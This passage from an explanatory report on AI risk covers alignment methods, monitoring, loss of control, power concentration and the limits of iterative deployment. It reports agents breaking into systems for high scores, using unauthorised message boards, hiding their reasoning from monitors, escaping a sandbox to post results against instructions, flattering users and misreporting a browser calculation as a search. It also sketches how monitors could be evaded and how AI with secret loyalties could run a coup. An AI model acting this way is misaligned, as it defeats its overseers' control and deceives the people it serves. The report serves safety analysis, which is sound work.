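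OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the methods are improving. Patel reports Christiano's view that better scoring will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Using several approaches helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three approaches each had an independent 40 per cent chance of working, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one worked, but the chance would be only 40 per cent if they all failed for the same reason. Christiano's organisation is working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10 per cent than 50.

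**Interpretability** is the attempt to understand a model by studying the numbers and signals inside it. If it worked well, developers could look for a dangerous plan before the model acted on it. MIRI objects that no separate part of a model is responsible for bad behaviour, since the machinery that lets an agent get around a software fault would also let it get around a supervisor. MIRI also fears that developers who reject every model with suspicious internal signals will end up with models whose signals merely look harmless. It quotes researchers on how little anyone understands these systems. Their remarks are from 2024 and therefore dated, but Pachocki, writing in September 2026, still compares the field to neuroscience, which can explain small mechanisms but not the behaviour of the whole.

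**Monitoring** means having people or other models watch what an agent does and writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, because a model that was penalized for writing down a bad plan might stop writing it down. Owain Evans says in lecture slides on AI reasoning that this approach also has a drawback, since the reasoning may drift into a strange dialect that people can't follow.

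Reading models' reasoning has been very useful so far. The investigators used it to find out why agents attacked Hugging Face. But Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on it less and less. Agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

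Tests in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) show that detection depends on how strong the monitoring model is compared with the agent. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps and the monitor has an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting each one. It will detect at least one step 97 per cent of the time. But a more capable agent might learn which actions the monitor misses and use only those, in which case the 97 per cent figure would no longer apply. Companies therefore need monitors that agents can't practise against, and someone with the authority to stop a run as soon as an alarm goes off.

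**Securing model weights** protects them against theft. Christiano wants the leading companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their weights and research secrets safe. If China stole a superintelligent model, he argues, the company that built it could no longer slow down, even if it saw the model going wrong. Zvi thinks a model can't be protected from a hostile state once it runs in commercial data centres around the world, but that one kept inside the company might be. Good security would also make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, but would do little to stop an agent from causing harm from the computers it is meant to run on.

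**Safety cases** bring all this evidence together in one argument. Pachocki wants developers to build a safety case for each more capable generation of AI, and outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce shared standards before development continues. Nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, told Tom Reed in June 2026 that the companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. A requirement for safety cases would therefore be strict only if auditors rejected optimistic arguments without strong evidence.

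A cheaper measure, which companies could start immediately, is to log every case of serious misbehaviour and investigate the worst ones for their causes in training, ideally with independent researchers. METR wants companies to do this, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has since said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training from May, about two months before the attack. A thorough investigation of the first message board might have prevented the attack.

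### Why the risk is hard to model, and why some call it near-term

Researchers can't estimate the risk of loss of control the way they estimate part of the biological risk, which is by testing what beginners can do in a laboratory with an AI model's help. The systems that would cause the worst cases don't exist yet, and a capable enough system might behave well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Christiano agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that loss of control has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to estimate its probability.

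The chance that all four steps are true is hard to estimate because the steps are connected. A training process that teaches models to cheat also makes them more likely to hide the cheating, and faster research leaves less time to fix either problem. If each step had an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. If the first has a 50 per cent chance and each later one has an 80 per cent chance given those before it, the total is about 26 per cent. Nobody knows which figures are right, and the choice between them changes the result about fourfold.

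The risk has become more urgent because agents in the 2026 incidents broke into real systems to get high scores, and evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI already speeds up its own development. Christiano sees a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, and MIRI does not rule out AI more capable than any human in one or two years.

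By the definition used here, irreversible loss of control is still a medium-term risk, because no publicly known system has shown that it could defeat a serious effort to stop it. That classification is less certain than the one for cyberattacks, since companies use models internally that outsiders have never tested. If Christiano is right about the timing, some protections, such as a secure data centre begun now, will come too late. Within months, however, companies can improve their monitoring and stop training agents on impossible tasks.

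## Concentration of power and gradual loss of human influence

Most people could lose their say in how their societies run even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Rulers and companies now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, strike or resign. AI could remove that dependence by doing their work. Rai reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that one company, person or country could use powerful AI to impose its interests on others. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put concentration of power among the five risks with the highest expected severity between 2025 and 2030.

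A small group might seize power deliberately, or institutions might slowly stop responding to people they no longer need, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

### How a small group could seize power

Large undertakings need many willing people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak to build the atomic bomb. A coup needs far fewer, but each of them can refuse or talk. Suppose 1,000 people have to keep a plot secret, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000:

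0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

If AI systems did most of the work and only 20 people had to know about the plot, the chance of keeping it secret would be 82 per cent. Real plotters choose people they trust, and some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters persuaded other forces to stay out. Still, AI would make the plotters' problem much easier.

An automated coup could go roughly like this:

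1. The armed forces give AI systems work that soldiers and officers used to do, perhaps in a hurry because a rival country is doing the same.
2. A small group gains control of enough of these systems. Their developers may have trained them to obey a head of state instead of the law, someone may have given them a secret loyalty, or the group may hack them.
3. The group orders the systems to take over the government. The soldiers who might have refused no longer have a part in carrying out the order.
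4. It uses AI to watch opponents and control information, so that nobody can reverse the takeover.

A model with a secret loyalty would behave normally until the person or group it served needed it, and it might pass the loyalty on to models it helps build. Anthropic's experiment with planted secret instructions involved a crude version of this concealment.

A group may not need a coup to gain power. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI companies provide most US federal tax revenue by 2032. When the president tries to block a merger between the two largest, economic models running on one company's AI predict a collapse, and the attempt fails. Citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger are told that it serves the national interest, because the same companies built the advisers.

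The argument that AI could automate a coup depends on four conditions: AI can do most of the work of an army or ministry, a small group controls it, the systems obey that group over the law, and everyone else reacts too late. Existing systems do not meet the first condition, so this is a medium-term or long-term risk. In one survey of AI researchers, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but the same chance for all human occupations only by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than AI's likely progress. In any case, a coup would not require AI that can do every occupation.

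There are good reasons for doubt. Mature democracies almost never have coups, powerful people would fight hard to keep what they have, and a group that captured one government would still be far from controlling the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the usual corrections would fail. That explanation is fairly strong for an automated coup, because the usual correction is people refusing orders, and automation could remove the need for those people. It is weaker for a company that merely becomes very rich, since a government that still commands its own forces could tax it or break it up.

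### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far.

A government funded mainly by taxes on its citizens' work has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI replaces much of their labour, AI companies will pay more of the tax, and that reason will weaken. AI could also police the streets and run government offices, so the government would need less cooperation from the public. Elections may continue, but politicians may increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

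Oil-rich "rentier states" provide some evidence for this. Governments funded by oil tend to depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments needed educated workers, which Kulveit and colleagues consider a substantial reason why both became democracies. But Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, presumably because it had strong institutions before the oil money arrived. Norwegians also still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

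Companies face a similar pressure, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Young people then have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, so fewer people can do those jobs and replacement becomes more likely. In culture, a belief that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but it could survive if AI systems produced and spread it.

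Trying to solve the problem in one area can make it worse in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but the state gains leverage over them just as it needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get land, energy or food. In Chin's model of absolute disempowerment, people lose their jobs and then the means to survive.

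### Would people really let this happen?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages could disappear but doubts that everyone would lose power. He argues that all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, unless AI systems earned wages, which governments could tax. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies are also few enough to coordinate, and AI that worked as intended would warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

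One reply is that ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he can't decide how the government spends it. Similarly, an AI system in a ministry might serve the ministry's interests rather than the minister's. But the history of the British crown also supports Davidson's argument, because it took a civil war, the execution of one king and the later overthrow of another to make kings give up their power.

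Davidson is probably right that a few people at the top would be the last to lose power. But he agrees that these pressures could take power from most people even if no elite set out to seize it, so his objection is more about who would be left in charge than about the danger to most people.

He also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. This seems right for many decisions. For example, a patient benefits from a better diagnosis whoever makes it. But even while the results are good, people need some way to take back the decisions they hand over, in case the AI turns out to be worse than they thought.

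Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that societies would slide towards catastrophe without resisting. He criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that strengthens the trend but none that weakens it, such as protest, political conflict or a change in public opinion. Suppose, as a simple model, that each year institutions hand AI 5 per cent of the decisions people still make. With no resistance, people would make 46 per cent of decisions after 15 years, and eventually almost none. If public pressure also took back a tenth of the delegated decisions each year, the human share would never fall below two-thirds.

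But that pressure may not stay constant. If it fell to 1 per cent a year, the human share would head towards 17 per cent. People may find it harder to resist the longer they wait, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička does not claim that resistance makes the future safe. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause major upheaval, as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

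### Why the loss is hard to measure

Forecasters need a way to measure lost human influence, but nobody agrees on one. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets conditions for such a measure in the simple case of one person with one AI adviser. One condition is that it should measure a person's ability to change what happens, not their luck. A pensioner whose adviser doubles her savings without asking her has more money but may have no more control over her life. Extending this to a whole country would be much harder. Even for military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define the problem, and warns that people might not detect the loss until they have already given up their authority.

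Each step may also bring benefits, such as less crime, less petty corruption and faster public services. Rising incomes can also hide a loss of influence. If an economy tripled in size while labour's share of income fell from 60 to 30 per cent, workers' total income would still be 50 per cent higher. Most voters would see this as a success, and by the time they wanted a different policy, they might have little bargaining power left.

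Estimates of the risk therefore rest on personal judgement. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. Davidson guesses otherwise, and no existing data could show which of them is closer to the truth.

### What to watch

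Researchers can still track parts of the process. Most of the indicators below come from Kulveit and colleagues, and the figures for countries and companies come from 80,000 Hours.

| Indicator | Available figure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of US income | About 60% for over a century | Hides who earns the money and who makes decisions |
| Consumer spending as a share of US GDP | About 70% | Would hold up if people lived on state payments |
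| Share of world output | No country above a quarter; no company as high as 1% | Ignores control of armies and information |
| Work or major decisions led by AI | 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026 | One unusual company, rated by its own models |
| Official decisions without human review | No reliable figure | A review may be a formality |

The labour figure predates the agents of 2026, so it is a baseline, not evidence that nothing has changed. It may also lag, because a company can hand decisions to AI before it cuts its wage bill. The share of government revenue from AI companies would test the argument about states more directly. Governments already have the tax records for this, but most would probably have to start from nothing to count unreviewed decisions.

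*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, provides some early evidence about individuals. Assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the users' values, and users seemed to follow them word for word. Among users who gave feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, for unknown reasons. Those users may not be typical, and the study measured individuals' situations rather than the power of voters or workers. ChatGPT alone has over 800 million weekly users, so even a problem that affected one in 1,000 of them would reach more than 800,000 people.

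### Protections, and which ones can't wait

**Limits on secret control** make it harder to plant a hidden loyalty in a model. A developer can require several people to approve any change to the model's training, keep records that nobody can alter alone, and let outside auditors look for hidden instructions. 80,000 Hours considers such audits and internal security fairly practical. Both work badly if the plotter runs the company and can dismiss the auditors, so auditors need legal protection and someone outside the company to report to.

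**Shared oversight of military and government AI** applies the same idea to the state. The systems should obey the law rather than a particular leader, and orders to use force inside the country should need approval from more than one branch of government. Buying from several suppliers would prevent one compromised model from controlling the whole force. Rules for domestic use need not apply to wartime tasks such as missile defence, where generals may object to delays.

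**Competition** between several companies with equally good models limits each one's power, and customers can leave a company that serves its owners too openly. But competition also pushes companies to remove human approval steps because they are slow, and wide access to models makes dangerous abilities harder to monitor. Competition probably helps most against a seizure of power, and it could speed up gradual disempowerment.

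**Laws can require a person to make or approve important decisions**, such as whether to jail someone or stop their benefits. But officials can comply without exercising any real judgment. An official who has to approve 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is too little time to question the AI's recommendation. A useful law would limit the caseload and require checks on how often officials overrule the AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to work only temporarily, since companies and countries that ignore them gain an advantage. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

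Davidson suggests leaving much of this work until the problems are clearer and better AI can help. Waiting is reasonable for tax rates or the exact list of decisions that need a human, since a legislature can revise these, but it does not work for military command rules and audits for secret loyalties. Once an army relies on AI, the people the rules are meant to restrain may control the systems that would enforce them, and a hidden loyalty may already have spread to newer models.

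Voting rights, the right to appeal to a person, and broad ownership of AI companies also need firm legal protection before labour loses much of its value. Workers and taxpayers can still demand these protections because governments need their labour and taxes. Statistical offices should also start counting official decisions that no person reviews, because ministries can't reconstruct those records later if they don't keep them now.

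## Learning from real-world deployment, and where it fails

Davidson suggests leaving much of the problem of gradual disempowerment until it becomes clearer, but this works only if people notice the problem while they can still fix it. OpenAI takes a similar approach to AI safety as a whole. Its policy of iterative deployment is to release systems step by step and use what it learns from each to make the next one safer. This has worked fairly well for faults that are common and easy to undo, but it offers much less protection against a disaster that would do irreversible harm the first time it happens.

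### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* begins with a change of mind. The company used to expect a single moment when AI would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. If progress happened that way, existing systems would reveal little about the one that mattered, and developers could only practise for it by treating weak models with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with AGI as one point along it. The argument then goes roughly like this:

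1. Progress is gradual, so each system has much in common with the next.
2. Real use reveals faults and kinds of misuse that research and tests miss.
3. Developers correct these before a more powerful system arrives.
4. The public meets AI in small steps and has time to adapt.

OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks ever outweigh its benefits, the company expects to test it in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the model develops.

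### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 was a text generator that OpenAI feared people would use for propaganda and spam. OpenAI released the smallest of its four versions in February 2019 and larger ones in May, August and November. Between releases, researchers at Cornell asked people how credible the model's text was. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The last increase in size added little credibility, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

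That finding was weak because people could download GPT-2's weights and run the model in private. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Holding back the largest version also delayed access to a similar model for only a limited time. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and one independent researcher announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

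OpenAI's recent account treats the GPT-2 release as an example of its old, overcautious thinking. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about the release and rejects this account. He says the release was already iterative deployment and did not depend on expecting a sudden jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Documents from the time support him. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report, explains that staged release gave it time to analyse risks as the models grew. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's plan to use findings from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones.

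Brundage is also the first author listed on OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which makes a strong case for learning from use. From June 2020, OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own computers and gave customers access over the internet, so it could see what they did and cut them off. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation. It stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse the model, but their purposes were much more varied and included spam for dubious medical products and racist role play.

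OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study showed the limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to think short posts might be the bigger danger. Research alone would probably not have corrected that mistake so quickly.

### Five days of flattery

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from users' reactions and internal data. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

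OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why nobody stopped the update. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the test and trial results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

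The trial had an easily missed flaw. One of its measures was users' thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also started to reward in training. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the trial.

Supporters and critics of iterative deployment can both cite this case. In five days, OpenAI found and fixed a fault that its tests had missed, and it learned that far more people than a year earlier were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But it learned these things by exposing a huge number of people to the fault, after its own staff had raised doubts. Seven weeks earlier, Brundage had warned that OpenAI seemed to be demanding overwhelming evidence of danger before it would hold a model back. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches based on testers' judgement even when the numbers looked good, and to consider an extra trial with volunteers.

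### What misuse reports can and can't show

Developers also learn things from malicious users that laboratory tests would not reveal. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026). About two-thirds had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Over the year, use for phishing fell, while use inside networks attackers had already entered rose. Anthropic also found that the standard catalogue of attackers' techniques has no category for an AI agent that runs a whole attack, so security teams who rely on it could overlook what makes such an attack unusual.

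The trend is harder to interpret. Medium- and high-risk users made up 33 per cent of the cases in the first half of the period and 56 per cent in the second, and Anthropic concluded that the threat was growing. That may well be right, but the share could also have risen because Anthropic caught fewer minor users. If it had caught 33 serious users and 67 minor ones in the first half, then 33 serious and 26 minor ones in the second, the share would have risen by the same amount. The figures also cover only the banned accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to study, so they leave out anyone it didn't detect.

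Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. Anthropic chose notable and novel cases, so the report can't show how common each kind of misuse is. Apart from one case of copying, none involved the company's strongest models. That may be because the restrictions on those models work, or because the people who misuse them are better at hiding.

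### Five conditions for learning safely

OpenAI could correct GPT-4o quickly because the circumstances were favourable. For iterative deployment to be a safe way to learn about a danger, five things need to be true:

- Somebody notices the harm.
- Each failure is limited.
- People can undo the damage, or at least recover from it.
- Developers correct the fault faster than the harm spreads.
- The next system resembles the current one closely enough for the lesson to apply.

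Withdrawing a model doesn't always undo the effects of its release. According to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks*, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba and accused it of using the answers to improve its own models. If that is true, Anthropic can close the accounts, but it can't remove what Alibaba's models have already learned. Developers can't withdraw open-weight models at all after release.

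Responding quickly matters even when each incident is small. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that people who wait to see the effects of exponential growth before responding will always respond too late. If a harm doubles every four months and the protection against it takes a year to build, the harm will be eight times as large by the time the protection is ready.

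He also questions whether early release gives society more time. In his view, ChatGPT set off a surge of interest and spending that sped up the whole field. People became familiar with AI sooner, but more powerful systems probably also arrived sooner, an effect OpenAI leaves out of its argument.

### How well one model predicts the next

OpenAI has tested the last of the five conditions, with better results than sceptics might expect. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took about 1.3 million real conversations from users who allowed this, removed identifying details, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Before GPT-5.4's release, they recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, which they later compared with what happened after release.

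Across several releases, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. For instance, if a model misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 messages, the prediction might have been 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The researchers found one new type of misbehaviour in this period, in which a model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. An automated search of the simulated conversations would also have caught it.

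This is good evidence that one model's use can teach developers about the next, at least for common faults and similar models. But the method can't measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages, and a behaviour just below that limit could occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. It also uses conversations people had with the older model, and people will ask a new model for different things if it can do something its predecessor couldn't.

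Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. Gradual progress can also produce a sudden change in what models can do. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Mythos Preview got only six steps further on average than the next best model, but it was the first to complete the whole attack.

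A simple calculation shows why this happens. If a model has to complete 32 steps in a row and succeeds at each with a probability of 90 per cent, it completes the whole task about 3 per cent of the time. If the probability rises to 98 per cent, it succeeds about half the time:

0.90³² ≈ 0.03

0.98³² ≈ 0.52

Someone monitoring the weaker model's use might have seen almost no completed attacks and concluded that the danger was remote. Developers can make this mistake less likely by tracking how well models perform individual steps, since this usually improves before models can complete the full task.

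### What a million safe uses prove

Even if the next model were identical, a clean record would say little about rare disasters. Suppose people use a system a million times without a disaster. As with a model that fails every task in a test, the upper limit is the risk per use, *p*, that would still produce this record one time in 20:

(1 − p)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p ≈ 0.000003

The 95 per cent upper limit is therefore about three disasters per million uses. This follows from the "rule of three": after *n* uses without an event, the limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*. At three disasters per million, a billion uses would lead to about 3,000 disasters. ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users would reach a billion uses in about nine days if each sent one message a week. The true risk may be far lower, or even zero, but the record can't show that.

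| Uses without a disaster | 95% upper limit on the risk per use | Disasters in a billion uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

OpenAI makes a similar point about its simulations. A sample of a million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million, yet that failure would happen around 100 times in a billion conversations.

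The rule assumes that every use carries the same risk, independent of the others, and that someone would notice a disaster. If people notice only one in ten disasters, the upper limit is ten times as high. Early users may be a poor sample, because a patient attacker can wait until the model is widely available. After a major update, developers have to start counting again or argue that the new model is similar enough for the old record to apply.

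### Faults that stay hidden

John Wentworth questions whether people will see the problems. His essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages. The developers stop reporting errors, so the executive sees fewer problems, but customers have as many as before. Wentworth thinks training on human ratings has the same effect on AI, because it removes the faults that people notice and leaves the others.

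GPT-4o partly fits this description because it learned to please the people who rated it. But users noticed the flattery within days, so training did not hide it for long. A better example would be a fault that nobody finds unpleasant, such as confident advice that is slightly wrong.

Sometimes people don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines an AI system that designs a cheap fusion generator. It works perfectly, and its owner publishes the plans without asking whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Ordinary use would not reveal the danger before somebody tried to build one. Other harms take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and the damage it did to people became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

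Wentworth concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should mostly prepare for cases where trial and error fails, because companies will fix the visible problems anyway. That is sensible advice for choosing research projects, but it is less convincing as a case against deployment, because trial and error can partly work. An early failure can alert researchers to a class of problem, even if they need other methods to solve it. Mowshowitz takes a middle position, supporting iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, on condition that companies also use it to work out when to stop.

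### The comparison with drug approval

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues in The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* that AI companies should meet the same burden of proof as drug companies, which have to test a product on informed volunteers and show that it is safe and effective before they sell it. He asks how people would react if a drug company sold a drug with known safety problems and promised to learn from its customers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to reckless experiments on the public.

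But drug approval also relies on learning from use. Companies begin with small groups, move on to larger ones, and continue to study a drug after approval. They need to because, by the rule of three, if 3,000 volunteers take a drug without a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Given what OpenAI learned from GPT-3, Mizrahi goes too far in calling iterative deployment empty as a safety measure.

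The comparison with drug trials fails in two other ways. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and a full trial of each would take longer than the product lasts. Volunteers in a drug trial also accept a risk to themselves, while the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may never have used the model. This second difference is a stronger argument for proof of safety before release than Mizrahi's own, because volunteers cannot consent on behalf of everyone else.

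OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. It has written that theory and tests can't predict every problem, so developers also need to learn from real-world use. The experience with GPT-3 and GPT-4o supports this, and it justifies a limited release under close observation. It doesn't show that a company should release a model to everyone and then look for problems. A reasonable compromise would be to let companies learn about a model's tone or accuracy from ordinary use, but require evidence of safety before release for anything that could cause irreversible harm to outsiders.

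### Where the conditions hold

| Risk | Do people see it? | Is it limited and reversible? | Can correction keep up? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Often, with closed models | Usually, unless many victims fail together | With closed models, but hardly with open ones | Works for small attacks |
| Biological misuse | Some attempts, but rarely their purpose | No | No | Fails |
| Loss of control | Clumsy failures, but perhaps not concealed ones | So far | Uncertain if AI speeds up research | Works only for early, contained failures |
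| Slow harm | Hardly | At first | Only if someone measures it for years | Fails without long-term records |

Iterative deployment works best for cyberattacks because they are frequent, most do limited damage, and developers can ban accounts while software makers fix the flaws. Stolen data can't be made secret again, but the victim usually survives. This approach fails when an attack on a shared supplier disables hundreds of organisations at once, or when cyber abilities increase suddenly from one model to the next. Developers should therefore give the strongest cyber abilities to a few vetted defenders first.

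People can safely learn from failed attempts to make biological weapons, but a single success could start an epidemic that no model update would stop. Anthropic's September report includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that Anthropic blocked a request and banned the accounts behind one operation, but that the operator was back within days. Anthropic also can't be certain what the research was for, so it can't reliably count attempts.

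Learning from deployment has had mixed results for loss of control. Developers have learned a great deal from agents that broke rules clumsily, and their simulations can catch some cases where a new model behaves worse than the last. Before releasing GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI found that it misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories of agent work. But that success depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, which may become less informative. The lessons could also become outdated quickly if AI research speeds up, because each model would then differ more from the one before. If an agent is capable enough to hide its intentions, developers might see no small failures to learn from before a large one.

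Harm that builds slowly rarely triggers a rollback. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The sycophancy appeared within days. If people gradually stopped checking AI advice over ten years, each month's users would look much like the previous month's, and satisfaction might even rise. To learn about such harm from deployment, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and compare them with people who use AI less.

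### Harm before release

Iterative deployment usually means releasing a model to the public, but an agent can cause harm as soon as a company runs it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored it. The model broke rules in ways the existing tests had not covered. In one case, a user told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but separate instructions for the task asked for a public post. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and posted the results publicly.

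OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access. Iterative deployment worked well here because only staff had access and OpenAI could stop the model.

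Even so, OpenAI could not fully undo the post, which was an entry in a public competition. It quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The method was a harmless way to train small language models faster. If the model had published something dangerous, closing the entry would have come too late.

OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access. Nine days earlier, agents in one of its tests had begun their attack on Hugging Face. The statement may be accurate for the use it describes, but a company can watch one group of agents closely and still miss what another group is doing. A rule that applies only at public release would not have covered either case.

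### Other ways to learn

Staged access limits how many people a fault can harm before the developer finds it. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. If 500 million people get it at once, it will harm 5,000 in the first week. If the developer starts with 1 per cent of them, it will harm about 50, which should be enough for someone monitoring the release to notice. But if the fault harms only one user in 100 million each week, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will harm no one in the first week of that stage and go undetected. Staging therefore works for moderately common faults, but for rare and terrible ones it helps mainly by letting the developer choose trustworthy users.

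Sealed tests let developers study dangerous abilities without giving anyone access to them. A biology test can use harmless stand-ins, as Hong and colleagues did, and an agent test can use a simulated network. The usual weakness is that models recognise tests, but they do so much less when the simulation is realistic. GPT-5.2 classified almost all traditional tests as tests. It classified only 5.1 per cent of OpenAI's simulated conversations that way, close to the 5.4 per cent of real conversations it mistook for tests.

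For agents, OpenAI used another model to simulate the outside tools, so the agent's commands never reached live systems. When that model had enough information about the original session, a program used to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones did little better than guessing. Outside researchers can do some of this with public data. When OpenAI's researchers used 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, their predictions of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to check whether a company's claims are plausible. But sealed tests must be properly isolated from outside systems, as the 2026 break-ins showed, and they can reveal only the dangers that somebody thought to simulate.

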